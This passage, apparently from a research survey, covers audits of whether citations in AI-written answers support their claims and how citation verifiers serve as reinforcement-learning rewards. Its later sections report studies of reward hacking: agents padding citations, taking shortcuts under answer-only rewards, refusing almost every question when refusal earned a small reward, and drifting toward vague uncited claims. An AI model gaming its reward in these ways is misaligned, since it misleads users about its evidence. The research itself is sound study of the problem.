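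These methods produced about 14,000 examples, which the researchers combined with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. In 2024, the best resulting model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of ten human-labelled datasets at about 1/400 of the cost, without splitting claims at test time. In the later comparison by Seo and colleagues, MiniCheck ranked fifth of nine models after the doubtful labels were removed.

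Overall accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of the near misses. The small experiment by Qiu and colleagues comes closer because they changed only the negative examples. DeBERTa recognised insufficient evidence about three times as often after training on near misses as after training on unrelated passages.

The synthetic labels also depend on the model that checks them. In MiniCheck's first method, a document becomes a negative example only if GPT-4 classifies the fact as no longer supported. If GPT-4 wrongly classifies the remaining text as support, the example is dropped, so the training set may lack the near misses that are hardest to recognise. In the second method, an automatic entailment check assigns the label directly, so a false acceptance becomes a positive training example.

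## Audits of citations in AI-written answers

An audit estimates how often the sources cited in AI-written answers support what the answers say. Published figures for unsupported material range from about one claim in ten to well over half. Much of this spread arises because audits use different units of analysis, standards of support and verifiers.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their statements. Suppose a search engine writes three sentences about the Orrin Bridge and cites the invented passages from the first section:

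- "The Orrin Bridge opened in 1931 and was the first bridge in its county to carry trams." (trams, photographers, paint)
- "The mayor cut the ribbon in May." (ribbon)
- "A local engineer designed it." (no citation)

The citations support two of the three sentences, so recall is 67%. Two of the four citations help, so precision is 50%. The photographers and paint passages lower precision but not recall, because the trams passage supports the first sentence without them. If the engine had cited only the photographers passage for that sentence, recall would drop to 33%.

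Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. Its verifier is TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. Let φ(text, *s*) be 1 if TRUE finds that the text entails statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. For a statement with a set of citations *C*:

- recall is 1 if φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1;
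- each citation *c* then has a precision of 1, unless φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.

If recall is 0, every citation for that statement also scores 0. The rule can penalize partial support. If the first sentence cited the trams and ribbon passages, the ribbon passage would count as irrelevant, though it confirms the year. Differences in scoring rules can greatly change the results. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), answers from GPT-3.5 had a precision of 39.5% under ALCE's rule and 72.3% under a revised one.

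In one ALCE experiment, GPT-3.5 answered ambiguous questions without retrieved passages, and a search component then attached the most similar Wikipedia passage it had retrieved to each sentence. These answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, almost as many as answers written from retrieved passages (40.4%). But their citation recall, scored with TRUE, was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6% for the answers written from passages. By this measure, the most similar passage usually did not support the sentence it was attached to.

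Later benchmarks have reused ALCE's measures with other verifiers. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied them to long documents with a small DeBERTa entailment model. GPT-4o's citation recall ranged from 38% on questions about a single document to 82.5% on finding planted information, so a model's citation score depends on the task.

### Four search engines in 2023

The usual historical baseline comes from human judges. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) sent 1,450 queries to four AI search engines in February and March 2023. Their 34 annotators used the "according to" test.

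| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

YouChat, which frequently gave no citations, considerably lowers the average recall. The other three engines average 65.0%, so the overall average does not describe a typical engine, though it is often quoted as if it did.

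People rated answers from engines with lower citation precision as more helpful, with a correlation of −0.96, though across only four engines. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because copying from sources makes citations more precise but can make answers less helpful. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. The sources supported these statements, but they didn't answer the question.

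### Working links to relevant pages

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited deep research agents, which search the web many times and then write a long report. They gave 14 models research questions from a pool of 130. A program split each report into sentences, matched them to their citations and downloaded the cited pages. Each pair of sentence and page then went through three checks:

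1. Does the link return a page?
2. Is the page on the same topic as the sentence?
3. Does the page support the facts in the sentence?

An LLM judge did the second and third checks. A claim failed the third check if the page contradicted it, didn't contain it or left the judge uncertain.

| Model | Facts supported | Page relevant | Link works | Questions with a cited report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
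| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | 91.1% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 89.8% | 99.2% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.2% | 83.9% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Codex | 54.1% | 91.9% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 88.3% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5% | 80.7% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
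| GPT-5.4 | 47.7% | 93.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2% | 82.9% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 51.4% | 64.9% | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.3% | 60.6% | 80.8% | 30.0% |
| OSS-120B | 24.4% | 68.7% | 83.9% | 40.0% |

The first eleven are the study's frontier models, although newer models have since overtaken them. All eleven scored above 80% for relevance, but only 39% to 77% for support. If every supporting page is also relevant, the difference between the two scores is the share of citations that lead to a relevant page without adequate support. That share ranges from 19% for Opus 4.5 to almost 49% for GPT-5 Mini. It is an upper limit on topical mention, because some of these pages probably support part of the sentence or contradict it.

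Each model may have received only 30 questions rather than 130, because every figure in the last column is a multiple of one thirtieth, and 130 questions can't produce 83.3% or 16.7%.

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025), an earlier test that supplied some of the questions, also measured whether cited pages supported their claims, and its scores were much higher. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that they ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also reports that the best system reached only 65% for citation quality on DRACO, a set of 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity. Citations are unlikely to have become this much worse within a year, so differences in method probably account for much of the gap.

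Relevance is also a poor guide to which systems cite well. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues tested how closely several automatic judges' rankings of report-writing systems matched reference rankings for content and citation support. One judge used GPT-4o-mini to check whether a report covered five expected points. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.669 with the reference for content and −0.048 with the one for citation support. An entailment model that compared each sentence with its first available source did better on citation support (0.527) and worse on content (0.245). These reference rankings came mostly from another automatic evaluator. On the final test, which used human assessments and weighted citations heavily, the entailment model scored 0.558 and the GPT-4o-mini judge 0.299.

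### Support falls as searches increase

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and other actions) that two models could make before writing.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: relevant | GPT-5.4: supported | Opus 4.6: relevant | Opus 4.6: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
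| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6, while relevance stayed above 92%. The paper's summary gives the average fall as "approximately 42%", which means 42 points. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload. They think a model with more sources can still find a page on the right topic but mixes up which page contained which fact.

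The paper gives no sample sizes for this test, but the percentages suggest they were small. GPT-5.4's scores for links, relevance and support with 100 tool calls exactly match 42, 41 and 16 out of 43 citations. With two calls, its 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, and the 80% for Opus could be four out of five. If so, the two-call scores are very imprecise. GPT-5.4's fall is probably too large to be chance, but the smaller fall for Opus is less certain.

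### How the method could lower the support scores

The program that matched sentences to citations applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Suppose a report says: "The Orrin Bridge is popular with photographers. It opened in 1931. Trams crossed it from the first morning." Only the last sentence has a citation, to a source about the trams, but the program pairs that source with all three sentences. The source is relevant to all of them but doesn't support the first, and the model may never have meant to cite it for that sentence.

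This rule would produce the same high relevance and low support as information overload. It could also explain part of the fall with search depth, if models that search more write longer passages between citations. Onweller and colleagues could test this by scoring only the sentences that contain a citation.

Truncating the source text could have a similar effect. The relevance judge received at most 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't specify whether the support judge had a limit, though its algorithm passes the same stored page text to both. A short extract is usually enough to identify a page's topic, but if the support judge received only that extract, it would have failed any claim whose evidence came later on the page. Deeper searches might also find longer documents, which would lose more text.

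Counting an empty or blocked page as "no support" lowers the support score, but it should lower the relevance score too. GPT-5.4 scored 93.7% on relevance, so missing pages can account for only a few percentage points of the 52% of its citations that failed the support check.

People reviewed 50 to 100 of the support judge's decisions to calibrate it. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the judge, and a review of this size can give only a rough estimate of the judge's error rate. For example, ten errors in 100 decisions would be compatible with a true error rate from about 5% to 17%.

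### Google's AI Overviews

The largest of these audits gives a much lower figure for unsupported claims. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending queries into Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split the summaries into 98,020 small claims and compared each with the text of all the pages the summary cited:

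- clear support: 84.6%;
- vague support: 4.4%;
- conflict between sources: 1.4%;
- contradiction by a source: 2.7%;
- no mention in any source: 7.0%.

The last three add up to 11.0%. In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, Petrova (2026) reported this as about one claim in nine.

This 11% and the 23% to 61% failure rates for the frontier research agents measure different things. A claim in an Overview could be supported by any of the cited pages, typically eight, whereas each sentence in a research report had to match a particular page. The 11% also applies to small claims rather than whole sentences. If each small claim has an 89% chance of support and the chances are independent, a sentence with three claims has only a 70% chance of full support.

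The "vague" label includes some claims that a strict judge would reject. In one example, an Overview stated that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. One source gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the ceremony's usual length. These sources make the claim more likely but don't establish it. If all vague claims counted as unsupported, the total would rise from 11.0% to 15.4%.

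Other choices pushed the figure up. Xu and colleagues couldn't download posts from social media and video sites, which make up about 14% of the citations, so a claim supported only by such a post would fail. If every failed claim in an Overview with a social media source were in fact supported, the total would drop to about 5.3%. Weather pages also changed after Google wrote its summary but before the researchers saved them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, compared with 95% in health.

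Two annotators checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and disagreed with two, both of which overstated the support for a claim. The check suggests that Grok rarely rejected claims that the saved pages supported. It is weak evidence of how often Grok accepted unsupported ones, because the sample included only 40 of the 87,204 accepted claims. In the two errors, Grok may only have chosen "clear" where the annotators chose "vague". But if both claims were unsupported, and so were 5% of all accepted claims, the unsupported total would be about 15%. With a sample of 40, the true error rate among accepted claims could also be three times that 5%.

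### Medical answers and long documents

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, which generates medical questions, collects answers from LLMs and checks each statement against the sources in the answer. Its verdicts agreed with the consensus of three US doctors 88% of the time. The published version appeared in 2025. Later papers cite the study's main result as 50% to 90% of answers not being fully supported by their sources.

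*CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) applies that range to citations, while Xu and colleagues apply it to statements. The original unit seems to be the whole answer, which is a much stricter standard. If an answer makes ten statements and each has an independent 90% chance of being supported, only about 35% of answers will be fully supported. The range therefore doesn't imply that most medical statements lacked a source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a review of health misinformation, describes the result more cautiously, saying that valid links didn't guarantee fully supported answers, even when the model had retrieved documents.

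*CiteVQA* (2026) tests how well models that read both text and images cite evidence within PDFs. For each of 1,897 questions about 711 documents, a model must give an answer and point to the evidence on the page. It gets credit only if both are right. The best of 20 models scored 76.0, and the leading open models scored below 25.0. Models often gave the right answer but pointed to the wrong place, an error that a test of answers alone would miss.

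Marking the evidence in advance makes an audit less dependent on a judge's reading of the source. But long documents often repeat the same fact, so a model may be marked wrong for citing a valid passage that is missing from the answer key.

A source can also support a claim and still be unreliable. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks the claim, the citation, the passage and the source's reliability together. Xu and colleagues came fairly close for one product, AI Overviews. They scored both the credibility of cited websites and support for the claims, and found the two largely independent. Choosing more credible sites would therefore not necessarily lead to better-supported claims.

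### How verifier errors change the result

Most of these audits use an AI verifier to measure a failure that AI verifiers often miss. If *s* is the true share of supported claims, FA the false acceptance rate and FR the false rejection rate, then:

reported support = *s* × (1 − FR) + (1 − *s*) × FA

The first term counts supported claims that the verifier accepts, and the second counts unsupported claims that it also accepts. The previous sections give two very different sets of error rates for Claude Opus 4.6. On the edited research report, it had a false acceptance rate of about 3% and a false rejection rate of about 32%. On court opinions with the wrong page cited, the rates were 63.5% and 4.1%. An audit with each set of rates would report:

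| True support | Reported, with the rates from the edited report | Reported, with the rates from court opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 80% |
| 80% | 55% | 89% |
| 95% | 65% | 94% |

When true support is 80%, the same model could therefore estimate support at 55% or 89%, depending on the material and the prompt. Both sets of rates also understate the differences between systems. A true difference of 30 points, between 50% and 80%, becomes about 20 points in the second column and 10 in the third.

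The same verifier can understate support for one system and overstate it for another. In Leung and colleagues' comparison of eight judges, GPT-5.4-mini had a false acceptance rate of about 14% and a false rejection rate of about 18%. That study shares an author with *Cited but Not Verified* and uses a very similar rule for failing a claim, so its error rates are a reasonable guide to how often the audit's judge might err. If the judge had these rates, the true support rate for Opus 4.5 would be 92% instead of the reported 77%, but for GPT-5 Mini it would be 37% instead of 39%. The corrections go in opposite directions because a system with more supported claims has more that can be falsely rejected and fewer that can be falsely accepted.

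The audit's judge can't have been as strict as Opus 4.6 was on the edited report. A verifier that rejects 32% of supported claims can find at most 68% of claims supported, but Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in the audit.

Constant verifier error rates can't explain the fall in support with search depth either. They shrink differences, so correcting for them would make the fall larger. With GPT-5.4-mini's error rates, the correction would change GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17% into one from 95% to 4%. The verifier could have created the fall only if its error rates changed with depth, for example because the pages became longer.

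An audit can also report a nearly correct average while getting many individual verdicts wrong. Across the whole comparison in ALCE, 85.1% of TRUE's recall verdicts matched human judgments, so about 15% were wrong. Yet for ordinary GPT-3.5 answers to ambiguous questions, recall was 75.3% by TRUE's verdicts and 74.7% by human judgments, so the false acceptances and false rejections must have nearly cancelled out.

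A verifier's errors cancel less well when a system uses the same verifier to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall according to TRUE. On the ambiguous questions, this raised citation recall by 8.6 points according to TRUE, but by only 4.6 according to people. Selection improved the citations, but it also favoured answers that TRUE wrongly accepted.

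## Verifiers as reward signals

When Gao and colleagues used TRUE to pick the best of four finished answers, some of TRUE's errors affected the choice, but GPT-3.5 itself stayed the same. Reinforcement learning does change the model, so if a verifier wrongly accepts some kind of citation, each round of training can make the model produce more of that kind.

Training on judgments of evidence goes back at least to 2022, when DeepMind introduced GopherCite, a model that backed its answers with quotations from web pages. People compared its answers, and a second model, trained to predict their preferences, supplied the reward. Current search agents usually get their reward from an answer key, an LLM judge or both.

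As described in the first section, training makes responses that score above their group's average more likely. A common algorithm for this, GRPO, often uses groups of 8 or 16 and turns each response's reward *R*ᵢ into an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The division can make the absolute size of a reward irrelevant. If fifteen responses score 0 and one scores 0.05, that one gets the same advantage as if it had scored 1.

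### Rewards that check only the answer

Many developers give a search agent a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent writes eight responses to "When did the Orrin Bridge open?" and all eight say 1931. Four cite a passage that gives the opening date, and four cite a note about 1931 litres of paint. Every response scores 1, so every advantage is 0 and training does nothing to discourage the useless citation. If the agent had also written some responses with wrong answers, training would have reinforced both citations equally.

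Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, describe two ways for an agent to earn this reward without doing the research. It can follow only some of the clues in a question, or invent a fact that happens to lead to the right answer.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured how much a model fails to learn when the reward depends only on its answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each explanation cites features of the request, such as the tool or the user's role. A program can calculate exactly which features determined the decision, so the cited features have a true quality score between 0 and 1.

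The model scored 0.731 before this training. It reached an average of 0.871 over two runs when rewarded for exactly the right reasons, but ended at 0.714 when rewarded only for stating the right decision. Under the decision-only reward, 137 of the 150 training steps produced no learning signal because nearly every response stated the right decision from the start.

### The citation reward in DR Tulu

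Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to write long, cited answers. Most of its reward design concerns the content of the answer, but it also includes a separate citation reward. The calculation has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, and join together all the snippets cited for each claim.
2. Ask an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, whether the joined text supports the claim. The support score *r* is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.
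3. Ask the judge whether the joined text is relevant to the claim. The relevance score *p* is 1 or 0.
4. Combine the two as F1 = 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0.

A claim without a citation gets *p* = 1. Its *r* is 1 if the judge decides that the claim needs no citation, and 0 otherwise. The final citation reward is 0.6 times the average F1 plus 0.4 times the share of cited snippets that the agent actually retrieved.

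The formula gives these results for an answer that makes a single claim and has at most one citation:

| Case | Support | Relevance | F1 | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved source gives full support | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| On-topic source gives no support, but the judge sees partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| On-topic source gives no support, and the judge notices | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
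| Off-topic source, and the judge notices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| No citation, although the claim needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No citation, and the claim needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

If the judge is right, F1 gives no credit for topical mention, because a score of 0 on either support or relevance makes the result 0. An ordinary average of the two would have given the photographers passage half a point for being about the bridge, while F1 gives it 0.

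One mistaken verdict of "partial support" raises F1 from 0 to two-thirds of the maximum. This is where GPT-4o was most lenient in the TREC comparison. If its labels there had gone into this formula, passages that the human judges had marked as giving no support would have averaged 0.46, and those with full support 0.89. (This assumes that GPT-4o would have called a passage relevant whenever it saw any support. Some of the human labels were also doubtful.)

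The part of the reward for retrieved snippets can also encourage useless citations. In an answer with no other citations, attaching the paint passage to a claim earns 0.40 even if the judge recognises the passage as useless, while leaving the claim uncited earns nothing. The effect is limited because once an answer has one valid citation, further ones add nothing to this part.

The relevance score also does little to discourage extra citations, because the judge receives all the snippets for a claim as one text. If an agent cites the trams, photographers and paint passages together, the joined text still supports the claim about the Orrin Bridge and is relevant to it, so F1 is 1. ALCE's precision rule would count two of the three citations as useless.

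DR Tulu has another defence against such tricks. During training, a second model compares the agent's responses and writes new scoring criteria, some of which penalise bad habits. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision.

They also switched off the citation reward after 650 of 4,000 training steps, because it had stopped improving the agent and the many calls to the judge slowed training. They restored it at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. This suggests that the other rewards were not enough to keep citations accurate. But they did no parallel run with the citation reward left on, and the reported drop doesn't distinguish missing citations from on-topic citations that don't support the claims they are attached to.

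### When "fully supported" means mostly supported

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained another agent of the same size and adapted DR Tulu's citation reward, including the F1 formula. Their published prompt defines the support labels loosely. A claim is "fully supported" if the snippet supports "most information in the statement". It is partially supported if the snippet supports more than half of the content but omits or contradicts a small portion. The two definitions overlap, so the judge could reasonably give either label to many claims.

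Suppose an agent writes "The mayor cut the ribbon on the Orrin Bridge on 4 May 1931, before a crowd of 1,200" and cites the ribbon passage, which supports everything except the crowd. The claim can count as fully supported under this definition and earn an F1 of 1, though it would fail the "according to" test. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn that adding an unsourced detail to a well-sourced sentence does not lower its reward.

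The loose wording mainly helps claims with partial support. It matters less for the photographers passage, which supports none of the claim's main points and should still get "no support". The judge that scores the report's content has a stricter prompt, with the instruction "Do not reward merely mentioning related topics", which the citation prompts lack.

Zhu and colleagues also extended the part of the reward for valid citations to favour citations spread evenly through the report and to include a bonus that grows with the number of different sources, up to six. A source counts if the agent retrieved it, whether or not it supports anything. Going from one source to six adds only about 0.013 at most to a total reward of 1, but this would decide which of two otherwise equal reports training favours.

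### How much more real support earns

A simple hypothetical model illustrates how a lenient verifier weakens the incentive to look for evidence. Suppose the verifier gives a citation a reward of 1 if it accepts the source and 0 if it rejects it. It accepts a supporting source with probability *a* and a non-supporting source with probability *b*. The agent's average reward is then *a* for a supporting source and *b* for a non-supporting one, so finding real support earns only *a* − *b* more.

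The acceptance rates of Claude Opus 4.6 on court opinions, with Verma's original prompt, give these values:

- against an unrelated case, *a* − *b* = 0.959 − 0.008, or about 0.95;
- against the wrong page of the right case, *a* − *b* = 0.959 − 0.635, or about 0.32.

Replacing an on-topic source with one that supports the claim would therefore gain the agent about a third as much as replacing an off-topic source. Verma's figures give 0.75 and 0.22 for GPT-4.1-mini, DR Tulu's judge. Neither model was judging citations for a reward in that study, and the prompts differ from DR Tulu's, so the values in real training could be higher or lower.

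Searching can also lower the reward. In the training by Zhang, Lv and colleagues, for instance, a response that exceeds the limit on length or tool calls scores 0. Suppose that further searching finds real support half the time and that the agent otherwise uses the source it already has. With Opus's rates, an agent that has the wrong page of the right case should stop searching if the risk of exceeding the limit is above about 20%, while an agent that has only an unrelated case should continue unless the risk is above about 98%.

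Gupta and Joshi give a general form of this result. Since *a* is 1 minus the false rejection rate and *b* is the false acceptance rate, *a* − *b* equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which is called Youden's index. Subtracting the group's average reward removes *b*, which is part of every response's expected reward, and leaves a training signal scaled by the index.

Dividing by the standard deviation restores some of the lost signal. If half of a large group cites real support and the rest cite unrelated cases, the average advantages of the two halves differ by 1.90, compared with 0.81 if the rest cite the wrong page instead. The difference is 2.4 times as large with unrelated cases as with wrong pages, down from 2.9 times without the division.

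According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the sign of the index determines whether training can work. If it is positive, errors mostly slow training. If it is zero or negative, more training doesn't help and may make the agent worse. At the same value of the index, false acceptances often do more damage than false rejections. All the values above are positive, so this theory predicts that training will eventually favor real support, provided the agent sometimes finds it.

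*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) supports that prediction for programming, where the verifier is a set of tests that some faulty programs pass. Wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training in any of the three families it tested. But in one run whose average looked harmless, close to half of the mistaken reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that inspection could have identified in advance.

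An average can also mislead for citations. The result Gupta and Joshi describe assumes that a verifier's errors depend only on whether the response is right. A judge that mistakes topical mention for support breaks this assumption, because its errors also depend on whether the citation is on topic. Suppose no response to a hard question finds real support. Half cite an unrelated case, and half cite the wrong page of the right case. At the rates above, Opus would accept 0.8% of the first half and 63.5% of the second. Training would then strongly favour on-topic citations, even though every response is wrong and the agent should have admitted that it found nothing.

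### When strict verifiers discourage citing

A verifier that often rejects good sources lowers *a*, which can give an agent a higher reward for not citing at all. DR Tulu's formula gives an uncited claim full marks for support and relevance if the judge decides that it needs no citation. Suppose a strict judge accepts 68% of supporting sources, as Opus 4.6 did on the edited research report, and an agent has found the trams passage. If the agent cites the passage for the precise claim about 1931 and the trams, the claim's F1 will average about 0.68, assuming every verdict is either full support or no support. A vague, uncited sentence such as "The Orrin Bridge has long served the county" will have a higher average F1 if the judge exempts it from citation more than 68% of the time.

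Rewarding citation support could also encourage hedged wording, because weaker claims are easier to support. Content rewards discourage hedging because they give credit for specific facts. The net effect depends on how the rewards are weighted. In Zhu and colleagues' agent, content makes up 50% of the total reward, while the F1 part of the citation reward makes up only 12%.

The best evidence that agents will take such an easy option concerns refusals. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require several searches. The agent got a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for replying "not enough information". When the reward for refusing was 0, the trained agent answered 49.3% of the questions correctly and refused 1.7%. When it was 0.05, the agent refused 99.9% and answered none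 correctly.

This looks irrational, since an agent that can answer half of the questions gives up an expected reward of about 0.5 to collect 0.05. The cause may be that GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Early in training, many groups probably contained only wrong answers and refusals, and in those groups a refusal worth 0.05 is reinforced as strongly as one worth 1. An agent first trained on 5,000 worked examples was less fragile. With a fixed reward of 0.2, it refused 24% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 55.2% to 48.8%.

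Zhang, Fan and colleagues therefore made the reward for refusing depend on the question. They first measured the share *p* of attempts that an agent without this reward got right, and treated any share below 0.05 as 0.05. The basic reward for refusing is 1 − *p*^γ, where a smaller γ encourages the agent to try. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected and raises it when the agent refuses less often.

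With this setting, the agent that had learned from worked examples refused 19% of the questions. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while its accuracy over all questions fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. Adjusting the reward for leaving a claim uncited might similarly prevent under-citing, but the experiment did not test this; it varied the reward for refusing to answer.

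### Rewards that require a chain of evidence

The citation reward in *Chaining the Evidence* ties the sources to the answer. An LLM first splits each training question into small statements with placeholders for the names that the agent has to find. Suppose the question is "Who designed the first bridge in the county to carry trams?" The statements are "X was the first bridge in the county to carry trams" and "Y designed X". A statement counts only if it passes three checks:

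- The agent's final response names X and, where relevant, Y.
- The web pages that the response cites fully support the statement with those names filled in.
- The statement connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements.

The evidence score is the share of statements that pass. The photographers passage would score zero because it supports neither statement. The connection check stops an agent from earning points for true, well-sourced facts about a different bridge.

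Zhang, Lv and colleagues combine this score with the answer reward:

reward = 0.7 × answer + 0.3 × answer × evidence

Here "answer" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and "evidence" is the response's evidence score divided by the highest one in its group. A right answer gets 0.7 with no evidence and 1 with the best evidence in the group, while a wrong answer gets 0 however well the agent cites. Because the evidence score is relative, a response with weak evidence still gets the full 0.3 if the other responses have weaker evidence.

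They compared this reward with an answer-only reward on four sets of difficult search questions. These are the percentages of right answers when the agents could use up to 128,000 tokens of context:

| Test | 4B: before, answer-only, with evidence | 30B: before, answer-only, with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 14.1, 14.7, 17.5 | 20.5, 18.9, 24.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 16.6, 17.5, 24.7 | 24.7, 26.1, 33.3 |
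| xbench-DeepSearch | 44.3, 41.3, 54.0 | 54.3, 52.0, 57.7 |
| GAIA | 46.0, 41.1, 50.2 | 50.8, 51.1, 56.3 |

Training used at most 64,000 tokens. The evidence reward did better in all eight comparisons, and the answer-only reward left the agents worse than before in four of them. Zhang, Lv and colleagues attribute the difference partly to shortcuts that the answer-only reward encouraged. These results suggest that rewarding evidence can improve answers. But the table measures only correct answers, not how often the final citations support the claims beside them.

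The evidence check also allows padding, because the judge reads all the cited pages together. The program limits this by using at most 20 cited addresses from each response, but an agent that needs three pages can still cite seventeen useless ones without penalty.

### A penalty for citing everything

*To Answer or to Abstain* adds a direct penalty for useless citations. The training questions come with a list of the facts needed to answer them, and an LLM judge compares the agent's citations with this list. It counts how many of the facts the citations contain, which gives a coverage score, and estimates how many of the citations are redundant or irrelevant. The penalty rises in steps, with thresholds at about 25% and 50% of the citations. After standardising each part within the group, Zhang, Fan and colleagues combine them:

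advantage = 2 × outcome + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

The photographers passage adds nothing to coverage and increases the penalty. The judge's task is also easier than in DR Tulu, since it only has to find known facts in the cited text, and its prompt excludes vague references. However, someone has to list the facts beforehand, and a good source that proves the answer another way could be falsely rejected as irrelevant.

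The weights can still reward over-citing. An agent that is unsure which of five documents contains the evidence may do best to cite all five, because a gain in coverage counts three times as much as an equal rise in redundancy. The main experiments compare different rewards for refusing, so they don't show how well the redundancy penalty works.

### What agents learn from lenient verifiers

Arunkumar and colleagues tested what happens when extra citations are not penalized. One of their faulty verifiers checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. An explanation that cites all ten features always passes this check. Similarly, the joined snippets in DR Tulu still support a claim after the agent adds useless ones.

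The agent learned to pad its explanations. In two runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. In one late example, it cited eight features when three determined the decision. By the end of the first run, the faulty verifier gave the agent a score of 0.940, but the agent's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Another verifier, which rewarded the agent for including the right features and ignored the wrong ones, also caused padding.

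At the same rate of ranking errors, verifiers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend a verifier that is too strict over one that is too lenient. That advice may not apply to citation rewards that let an agent score well by leaving the citation out. The agents in their study could not do this, because an explanation without reasons scored zero under the exact reward.

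The sufficiency check did harm in all ten replication runs, which used different software and two base models, and the harm was statistically clear in seven. It was smaller than in the original runs, which ended 0.218 below the exact reward, while the replications ended 0.017 to 0.096 below. One LLM judge, a version of Claude Haiku, caused no measurable harm in the single run that used it. It ranked explanations well, which suggests that training with an LLM judge doesn't always lead to padding.

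In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to give open-ended medical and scientific answers, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. The verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria, such as facts the answer should include. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the same answers. The verifier's credit for a criterion counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

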